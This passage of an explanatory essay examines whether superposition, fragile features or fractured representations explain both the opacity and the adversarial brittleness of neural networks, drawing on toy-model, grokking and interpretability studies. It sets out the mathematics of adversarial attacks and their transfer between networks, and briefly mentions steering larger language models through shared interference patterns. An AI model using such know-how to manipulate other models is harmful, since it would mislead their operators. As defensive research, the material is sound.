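If all the directions are at right angles, this measurement detects only fur. But an n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, so a network that represents more than n features must let some of them overlap. Overlap is the dot product of two directions, which is 0 at right angles and 1 when they coincide. If "wheel" overlaps "fur" by 0.1, every unit of wheel adds 0.1 to the reading for fur, an effect called interference.

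Networks can tolerate interference as long as features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Only a few features are active at once, so the network can remove the small false readings by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero. But an attacker can choose inputs that activate many overlapping features together.

Suppose a target feature overlaps 100 others by 0.1 each. An attacker alters the picture so that each of the 100 changes by 0.05, always in the direction that raises the target. The reading for the target moves by

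100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5

If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel out, and the typical movement would be

√100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05

If the network ignores any reading below 0.2, random changes of this size would pass that threshold less than once in ten thousand tries, but the attacker passes it easily. With N overlapping features, the attacker does √N times as well as chance, so the advantage grows as the network represents more features. The 100 changes have nothing in common except their overlap with the target, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise to people. False readings in one layer also become inputs to the next, where the attacker can repeat the attack.

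Overlap could also make a network hard to read. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, and each of these neurons will respond to things that seem unrelated. Superposition would then cause both opacity and brittleness, as the common-cause claim requires.

Superposition is less closely linked to opacity than it looks. Bereska and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic without it. Two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, yet the features do not interfere. Dropout, a training method that switches neurons off at random, gives a practical example. Earlier work found that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network spreads each feature over several neurons in case some are switched off. When Bereska and colleagues measured superposition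 under dropout, the number of features fell by as much as half. Reducing superposition therefore need not make the neurons easier to read.

Interference is also an explanation only for adversarial examples, not for brittleness in general. Removing every overlap between features would not have helped Marcus's copying networks, whose training data fitted two rules equally well, or a network that follows the rule "go by colour", which uses only one feature.

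### Toy networks with 100 features and 20 neurons

Gorton and Lewis tested their idea on a toy network that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The input x is a list of 100 numbers, each of which counts as one feature and is zero with a probability that the experimenters choose. The network squeezes the list into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

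W is a table of weights with 20 rows and 100 columns, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Column i of W is the direction for feature i. The experimenters built the features themselves, so they can measure superposition exactly, which nobody can do in a real network. A column has a length of about 1 if the network has learned that feature and about 0 if it has not. Adding up the squares of all the weights therefore gives roughly the number of features learned, and dividing by m, the number of hidden units, gives the features per dimension:

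‖W‖² / m

The printed formula divides by n, but the paper uses n for the 100 features and m for the 20 hidden units, so the divisor must be m. A value above 1 means superposition, and a network that represented all 100 features would score about 5.

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present, from every input to only 10% of inputs. Superposition increased as the features became sparser. They then attacked each network by searching for the change to the input that most damaged the reconstruction, limiting the change to 10% of the average size of an input. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. With an older attack designed by Elhage's team, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

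The one exception was a dip in vulnerability among networks whose features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The dip probably occurred because an active feature in such a pair gives its partner a negative value, which ReLU sets to zero.

One possible objection is that changing the sparsity changes the test as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis reply that this should have worked against their result, because with fewer features active, more of the ReLUs output zero and block the attack. Their next experiment answers the objection better. They trained new networks over the same range of sparsity on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these adversarially trained networks were harder to attack and had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In a pair of networks they examined closely, average interference between different features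 was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Attacks switched on many interfering features at once in the ordinary network, but hardly did so in the other.

In these toy networks, more superposition reduces robustness, and training for robustness reduces superposition. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the total.

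### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

An even simpler network shows how superposition alone can create an adversarial example. The network has to pick whichever of four classes, A to D, has the most evidence for it, but it has only two dimensions to store the evidence. Suppose A and C lie at opposite ends of one axis, and B and D at opposite ends of the other. The score for A is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and the score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D.

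| Input | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Evidence for C | Evidence for D | Score for A | Score for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| Altered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.9 | B |

A still has the most evidence after the change, but a little irrelevant evidence for C has pushed A's score below B's. In a network with four dimensions, evidence for C would not have affected A's score, and the answer would have stayed correct.

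Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied larger networks of this kind and worked out the best possible attack. To push the answer from class j to class k with a change of limited size, the attacker should alter the inputs in the proportions

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here Wₑ is the table of weights that compresses the input, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions for the two classes. Each piece of evidence should change in proportion to its overlap with the difference between these two directions. Stevinson and colleagues then ran a standard attack, which repeatedly follows the gradient and uses no theory of superposition. The similarity between its attacks and the predicted ones was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match. Random changes scored 0.

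The match is less impressive than it sounds, because in a linear network like this one the gradient points along the predicted direction with or without superposition. With superposition, that direction also includes evidence for classes unrelated to j or k.

Their results on transfer are more informative. Attackers have long known that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another trained separately. In these experiments, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the two networks arranged their features differently and 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same. Networks trained on similar data tend to develop similar arrangements, so they end up with the same weak points. *Signal in the Noise* reports a similar result in language models. The researchers took patterns of interference that two small models shared and used them to change the behaviour of larger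 models predictably, without access to their internals.

Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. A network with no overlapping features could still be easy to fool for other reasons.

### Image networks of ordinary size

Gorton and Lewis manipulated superposition only in toy networks. For a realistic case, they used versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, that another team had adversarially trained at different strengths. They could not measure superposition directly there, so they relied on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list. The reconstruction should be less accurate if the first network has many overlapping features.

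The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately when allowed the same number of active features, which suggests that those networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they cannot think of any other change that would have this effect. This argument is fairly weak, because adversarial training changes a network in many ways and reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly.

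They also compared how many features were active on ordinary and attacked pictures. In the last layer, a strong attack with many small steps raised the number from about 126 to 351, while a weaker one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the interference account, in which an attacker pushes on many features at once. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures might also need more features to describe any unfamiliar activity. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same size would help to tell these explanations apart.

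Stevinson and colleagues manipulated superposition in larger networks. They trained vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. This layer had between 20 and 100 dimensions for a task with 100 classes. Successful attacks had the structure that the theory predicts. The narrow layer is artificial, but many networks already have something similar. ResNet18, for instance, uses 512 numbers to choose among 1,000 classes.

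The main evidence against a simple version of the theory comes from Bereska and colleagues, who designed a way to count features in real networks. They train a sparse autoencoder, add up the activity of each feature over many inputs, and convert the totals into shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is only about 2.6, because rarely active features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. In toy models, where the right answer is known, the measure's correlation with it was 0.94.

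If adversarial examples come from superposition, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every case. Bereska and colleagues found that the effect varied with the task and the size of the network. When networks had to distinguish only two classes of image, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. Small networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while networks with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet18 trained on a ten-class dataset, adversarial training reduced the number of features in the early layers by up to half and increased it up to fourfold in the deep layers.

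Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one short of capacity does so by dropping them. This may reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose ResNet18 sorted images into 1,000 classes and so probably had no spare capacity. However, the feature counts depend on how the experimenters set up the autoencoder, and some patterns in the data remain unexplained, including cases where mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

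The number of features also doesn't determine how much they interfere with each other. A network could add features and still arrange them so that an attacker gains less from the overlaps. The results therefore refute the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition, but they don't rule out the interference mechanism. They are harder to reconcile with the link to opacity. If adversarial training makes networks more readable even when it adds features, something other than reduced superposition must be responsible. Bereska and colleagues did not measure readability, so nobody knows whether the networks that gained features became easier to interpret. As a direct test, they suggest restricting superposition through a network's design and checking whether robustness improves.

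### Fragile features as a rival explanation

In 2019, before the superposition theory, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues explained adversarial examples by arguing that pictures contain faint patterns that predict the right label but do not survive small changes. People don't notice these "non-robust features", but training rewards a network for using them. To support this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures to make a network give them a chosen wrong label, relabelled the pictures to match, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations, which looked like noise, must have carried real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis instead interpret this result to mean that attacks activate interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

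Fragile features would be a different common cause of opacity and brittleness. A network that relies on patterns people cannot see is hard to interpret, and it is easy to fool because those patterns are easy to disturb. Adversarial training makes the patterns unreliable, so the network stops using them and becomes easier to interpret and harder to fool.

The loss of accuracy also fits this account, because the network stops using patterns that were informative on ordinary pictures, as colour was with the old printer. According to the superposition theory, accuracy falls because a network can hold fewer features when it must keep them apart. On either theory, the loss does not count against a common cause.

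Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. He proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. To test this, he used the same toy network with 100 features, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and the values of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. At all four levels of sparsity he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training dropped none.

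The result is clean, but the experiment's design nearly guarantees it. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average size of an input, and the strong features account for almost all of that size. That budget is about five times the largest value a weak feature can have. The attacker could therefore swamp any weak feature, so it is unsurprising that the network stopped using them. Elimadi acknowledges that his fragile features only approximate those in real pictures, which are fragile and also useful for telling classes apart. His experiment shows that the proposed causal chain can occur, but not that it explains what happens in image classifiers.

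### Cammarata's challenge

All these accounts assume that networks pack unrelated things into the same neurons. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged that assumption in an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He works at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis also worked when they wrote their paper. Cammarata had helped to establish the view he now rejects. He co-authored an influential 2020 study of neurons in image networks, and in 2023 he led an OpenAI project that used one language model to explain the neurons of another.

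Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years researchers cited it as evidence that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and decided that it detects V shapes. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

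Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay's main argument at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixing comes from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones as it learns. One neuron in a language model began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. Another neuron responded to "pr" and also to long strings of apparently random characters from web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words.

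Superposition, by contrast, requires the things that share a neuron to be unrelated. The network can put them in one neuron because they seldom occur together. Cammarata doesn't deny that this could happen, but he thinks it explains very little of what people have called polysemantic. He blames much of the rest on poor tools and poor explanations, and says the word "polysemantic" often describes the observer more than the neuron.

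His figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large language model whose weights anyone can download. He counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "neuron poles". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

Some readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons interpreted in the 2023 project. Mowshowitz warns that the figures are not comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model, and counted whole neurons. Cammarata has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern tools, which allows a fairer comparison. He estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference from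 1.7%. But the 1.7% counted neurons that could be explained with the tools of the day, while the 70% depends on what the auditors accept as one main meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* in IBTimes UK. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection to the standard is fair, because with enough ingenuity a person can find a theme connecting almost any set of things. The test of a proposed meaning is therefore whether it predicts what the neuron will respond to next. The V-shape reading does reasonably well on this test, since it covers pool tables and leaves out the dobermann.

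Nanda also worries that even if researchers can say what each neuron mostly does, they cannot easily guarantee that they have found everything it does, especially in combination with other neurons.

### Sparse circuits and weak activations

Independent work supports part of Cammarata's view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, then fixed all but the top-ranked ones at their average activity. With only about 200 neurons left to vary, the preference was almost unchanged. When they fixed those 200 instead, it almost disappeared. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had introduced because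 they thought neurons too tangled to study, did no better.

Earlier studies missed this partly because they measured the output of each block of neurons instead of the neurons themselves. In a language model, a block's output combines the contributions of many neurons and is added to a shared channel that carries information from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues found that circuits were about 100 times smaller when they measured the neurons than when they measured the block's output.

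Cammarata and the superposition researchers could therefore each be right about a different part of a network. Most neurons might have one main function while the shared channel still has more features than dimensions. In Llama 3 8B, the channel has 4,096 dimensions, and its contents determine the model's output from among more than 128,000 words and parts of words, so features in the channel must overlap even if each neuron has only one function.

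A second post from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed within a month and may be the technical paper that Cammarata had promised. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises its evidence. When Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in models that use only some of their neurons for each piece of text, error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons fired in one kind of context for one kind of reason, and explanations written by a program could predict when they would fire.

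The result on weak activations means that people interpreting a network can ignore most of its activity on a given piece of text. Weak activations can still matter in an attack, however. In the calculation with 100 overlapping features, the attack moved each feature by only 0.05, a change that an auditor looking for a neuron's main job would reasonably ignore. The attack worked because all the small changes added up in the same direction, which would almost never happen with ordinary text. A network could therefore pass Cammarata's audit and still be vulnerable through the activations that the audit leaves out.

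If Cammarata is right, generalisation produces some of the apparent disorder in networks, whereas Saba's argument suggests the opposite. Superposition might still explain adversarial examples, but it would no longer explain why people find networks hard to read. This kind of generalisation also has risks, because a neuron that groups things by a V-shaped outline can be easy to read and still help a network mistake a flame for a cat.

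The results depend heavily on the text that Goodfire's researchers used. testingthewaters asks what was in it and would like to see the same methods applied to gibberish, to patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and to prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Interference should matter most on these inputs, so they would also be the best test of whether neurons that are readable on ordinary text stay readable under attack.

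## Trained networks taken apart: memorised answers, rules of thumb and algorithms

Saba assumed for simplicity that a neural network answers by looking up similar cases. Researchers who have taken real networks apart have found memorised answers, loose collections of narrow rules and, in a few small networks, a complete algorithm. If opacity and brittleness have a common cause, the networks that cope with new inputs should also be the ones whose workings people can understand.

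### Addition on a clock

The clearest case is a small network that does modular addition, which works like counting hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 makes 4 because the count starts again after 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small transformers that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models.

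There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. Experimenters train the network on some of them and test it on the others. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), for example, uses a random 30% for training, about 3,830 sums. For a long time the network gets only the training sums right, evidently because it has memorised them. Much later, with no new data, it starts getting the others right too. Researchers call this late improvement **grokking**.

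Nanda and colleagues found that once the network generalises, it turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and outputs the number whose angle matches the total. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the angle of 4.

The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, which it combines using two identities from school trigonometry:

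cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = 270° and y = 210°, these give −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120°. The network then gives every possible answer a score. If z is the angle of a candidate answer, its score is

cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z = cos(x + y − z)

The score is highest, at 1, when the candidate's angle matches the total, so 4 wins. But it wins narrowly, since 3 and 5 both score 0.87. On a clock with 113 hours the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, and a little noise would be enough to cause mistakes. The network therefore does the calculation at several "frequencies", as if the hand moved at several speeds, and adds up the scores. Adding a second speed of 150° per hour to the 12-hour example gives these totals:

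| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 or 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 or 8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 11 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by analysing the network's weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies from its internal signals. They also tracked the algorithm as it formed during training. The network first memorises answers, then gradually builds the trigonometric circuit with little outward sign, and finally loses the memorised answers in a phase called "cleanup". *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the test score improves so late because noise from the memorised answers masks the general algorithm until cleanup.

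Grokking depends on the amount of training data and on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the network as containing two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and argues that the network comes to rely on the general one because it is more efficient. A memorising circuit needs extra weights for every sum it stores, while the trigonometric circuit uses the same weights for all of them.

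### Did the network become more readable?

In this case, generalisation and a short description go together. Once the network generalises, it can be described in a few lines of trigonometry instead of a list of some 3,830 memorised answers. To some extent this had to happen, because a network that answers 12,769 sums correctly after seeing 3,830 must contain something more compact than a table of the answers.

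That description is hard to find. The weights don't look any more orderly to an untrained eye after grokking than before. Five researchers needed a good deal of Fourier analysis, the mathematics of breaking signals into waves, to work out how a single-layer network does a kind of addition that a child can do on a clock. Few people would have guessed the network's method, since a person would simply add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), models without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input, can learn to do the same task by a different method, without the trigonometric identities.

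Like Marcus's copying networks, the clock network has learned more than a look-up table. It generalises to new pairs of the same 113 numbers, which is the easiest of the four kinds of generalisation. But it has no input for a 114th number, so it falls short of Saba's AG1, which could add any two numbers.

Later work suggests that the finding holds for more than one network design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds delayed generalisation and the same trigonometric structure in an image-generating network that receives the numbers as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* restricts the network's architecture to remove some of the freedom that lets it memorise, for instance by forcing it to treat a + b and b + a alike, and reports that generalisation arrives sooner. This change repairs a supposed defect, which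 is the kind of evidence the common-cause claim needs. But the researchers knew in advance what the right solution looked like, which is rarely true outside arithmetic.

### Rules of thumb in larger models

Researchers have found less elegant methods in large language models, which learn arithmetic alongside everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the procedure that such models use for sums and found many narrow rules of thumb instead. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that applies only when the numbers fall within a certain range. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also adds partly by rule of thumb, making rough estimates.

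An invented example shows how narrow rules can produce an exact answer. Take 47 + 38 and three rules:

- A number in the forties plus one in the thirties makes between 70 and 88.
- Numbers ending in 7 and 8 make a number ending in 5.
- If both numbers end in 5 or more, a number in the forties plus one in the thirties makes at least 80.

The first two rules narrow the answer to 75 or 85, and the third selects 85. None of the rules is an addition algorithm, but together they get this sum right, and a few dozen more could cover all the two-digit sums. If training never produced the third rule, the model would have no way to select between 75 and 85 and might well be wrong by ten. The three rules don't help with 547 + 238 unless the model also has a mechanism for hundreds.

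So a system like this fails on problems its rules don't cover, which aren't necessarily the problems people find hard. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and asked how many things they had. It correctly answered 9 all three times. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues also cite work in which language models did well at arithmetic in base 10 but struggled in base 9, where the same procedure applies but the training data have far fewer examples.

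Researchers trained a transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the pieces on the board. Many people took this as evidence of a world model. Closer study showed that the transformer tracked the pieces with a large collection of local rules. One of them applies only when a player has just moved to square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent. A person would apply one rule about capturing pieces everywhere on the board.

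These findings are awkward for the common-cause claim, because each rule of thumb is easy to read. Most people would find the rule about A4 easier to follow than the trigonometry in the clock network. But nobody can hold the whole collection in mind, because there are so many rules and their combined effect depends on how they overlap. Whether such a network counts as readable therefore depends on whether one inspects the individual rules or the whole collection.

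### Taxi routes without a street map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a transformer trained on taxi routes through New York. The network gave valid directions, so an ordinary test would have suggested that it had learned the street layout. But the map that the researchers reconstructed from its directions was incoherent, and the network failed when they forced it to take detours.

On a coherent map, the roads from a corner to the destination don't depend on the route taken to that corner. Two taxis that arrive from different directions may face different ways, but the same roads lead on to the destination. A network that has learned which turns usually follow which will do well without a coherent map as long as the trip resembles those in its training data, but a detour ends that resemblance. In the terms of the causal-model theorems, closing a street is a local intervention, and a network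 that coped with every closure would have had to learn the actual layout.

Here the missing model and the brittleness are clearly connected. Opacity played no part, since the researchers could tell without examining any neurons, and before anyone relied on the network in traffic, that it had no proper map.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues regard the rules of thumb as symptoms of a general fault, which they call **fractured entangled representation**. "Fractured" means that a network holds one idea in several unconnected pieces, each of which works only in certain contexts. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing someone's hair colour in a generated picture also alters the trees in the background. The researchers compare such a network to badly written software, where programmers have copied the same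 code into many files with slight variations.

If Kumar and colleagues are right, this disorder is a third candidate for the common cause, after the missing causal model and superposition. A network with fractured ideas is brittle because it has no copy of the idea for an unfamiliar context, and it is hard to read because the pieces are scattered and interfere with each other. They suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are likely consequences of the same disorder.

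Their main evidence is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program produced the next generation by altering the small networks that had drawn the parents. Each network draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Researchers can draw each neuron's activity in the same way and see what the neuron does for every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

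Kumar and colleagues rearranged the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network of the same shape from random weights, using gradient descent, to copy the picture, and it produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

The two networks differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and lasts to the end, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, many neurons show irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull, and the two halves match only in the final layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in some meaningless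 way. They picked the best-looking examples for both networks, but they have published the full set.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network was just as orderly as the bred one, but with each feature spread over a combination of neurons. They redrew the activity along its main directions of variation and changed many weights at once in random directions. The bred skull still varied in sensible ways, while the trained one still lost its shape.

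They think the difference comes largely from the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, so everything later was built on it. Gradient descent optimised for the finished picture from the start, with nothing to favour learning symmetry first. An earlier experiment ran Picbreeder's evolutionary program with a finished picture as a fixed target instead of visitors' choices, and it also produced bloated networks. So the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

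Kumar and colleagues infer from this that fracture harms generalisation where training data are scarce, especially at the frontiers of knowledge. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that ordinary training produces such representations, but leaves the experiments for later. The skull experiment doesn't test generalisation. Both networks give the same colour for every pixel in the picture, so neither is more brittle in the ordinary sense of doing worse when its inputs change. Varying a weight damages the network rather than changing its input. It may well show how easily each network could learn to draw a different skull, which matters, but testing this would require training both on a second skull and comparing them. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether a network trained on two skulls, or eight, or trillions, would learn symmetry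 without help.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is mostly uneven behaviour. In 2025 ChatGPT's image generator could draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb every time they asked, but it failed whenever they asked for an ape instead. They take this as a hint that the generator has separate procedures for the two kinds of hand. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the output alone how many procedures produced it. When GPT-4 learned to count chickens, it might have merged its separate ways of adding, or it might have acquired one more for chickens, and Kumar and colleagues admit that they cannot tell which. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes don't count against it, only examining the network's internals can settle the question.

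The skulls show that a readable network can match an opaque one exactly, so there need not be a trade-off between readability and accuracy. However, visitors bred the readable one by following whatever they found interesting, without setting out to make a skull. People tend to like symmetry, which may be one reason the result makes sense to them. An engineer who needs a network for a particular task cannot count on finding a readable one this way.

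### Predicting which rule a network will follow

The skull experiment compares readability but does not measure brittleness. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured both the inner workings of hundreds of networks and their behaviour when the data shifted.

Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. As with Marcus's even numbers, the training data fitted two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it pairs with. The string "(())" passes both rules and "(()))" fails both. They then tested the networks on strings like "))((", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

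All 270 networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the test strings, some counted, some more or less followed the nesting rule, and others fell somewhere in between. Another 18 used a cruder rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. All 18 had a single layer and were trained without weight decay, and weight decay probably removes such leftover rules. If Li and colleagues are right, a network can contain a bad rule that no test on familiar data will reveal.

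Li and colleagues tried to predict what each network would do by examining its attention heads, the components that determine how much each position in the input contributes to the result, on familiar strings only. In some networks, a head picked out exactly the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, or exactly the other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head later rejected most of the badly nested strings. About a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head, so the lack of one was weaker evidence of how a network would behave.

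They then tried to identify the nesting networks among networks they had set aside. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis for the prediction | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has one of these heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
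| Five simple statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Only the number of layers, their width and the weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who had already trained many networks with the same settings would do better not to look inside. Looking inside helps when the settings are new, but it gives only a useful hint, not a guarantee. In a second experiment, 79 language models turned English statements into questions, and the score for a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb was similar, at 0.76.

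A head that predicts the nesting rule need not help to carry it out. Li and colleagues checked this by ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with heads that consistently picked out the offending positions got worse at rejecting badly nested strings. But networks with another type of head, which tracked the nesting rule just as closely, got better, so those heads had been hindering performance. In the language models, disabling the predictive heads changed almost nothing. Those heads therefore carry information about nesting without causing the network's behaviour, and an explanation that treated them as the cause would not be faithful.

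The ablations also showed that researchers can overlook important heads if they test only on familiar data. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup circuits that can take over on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

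This study is some of the best support for the inspection claim, since it shows that internals can reveal how a network will treat unfamiliar data before it is tested on any. It gives weaker support to the common-cause claim. The counting rule is at least as easy to understand as the nesting rule, and is a failure here only because Li and colleagues chose nesting as the right answer. They also knew both candidate rules in advance and could train hundreds of networks to learn which signs went with which rule, which engineers can seldom do. Predictions of this kind are rare in the field. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that interpretability research mostly describes finished models, and that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in training.

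Jason Gross and colleagues have tied understanding to mathematical proof, which is firmer than correlation. One can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. This takes 12,769 runs for the clock network and is infeasible for a language model. Someone who knows how the network works can write a shorter proof, for example by proving once that the angles add up correctly for all pairs. Gross and colleagues found that better mechanistic understanding makes shorter proofs possible. This gives "understanding" a meaning that doesn't depend on whether a person finds an explanation satisfying, because a false account of the mechanism will not yield a valid proof. But a proof covers only the inputs it mentions. A short proof that a bracket network is right about all the familiar strings would not show whether it is right about "))((".

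### Plausible accounts of random networks

These studies depend on researchers being able to tell a real mechanism from an imaginary one. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and applied the standard analysis of the time. Regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. A scan involves so many measurements that some will match any pattern by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this.

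*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so contains no mechanism to find. Yet several popular methods seem to find one. Maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier can still look convincing after its weights are scrambled. Sparse autoencoders extract seemingly meaningful features from untrained transformers, and circuit searches find circuits in them.

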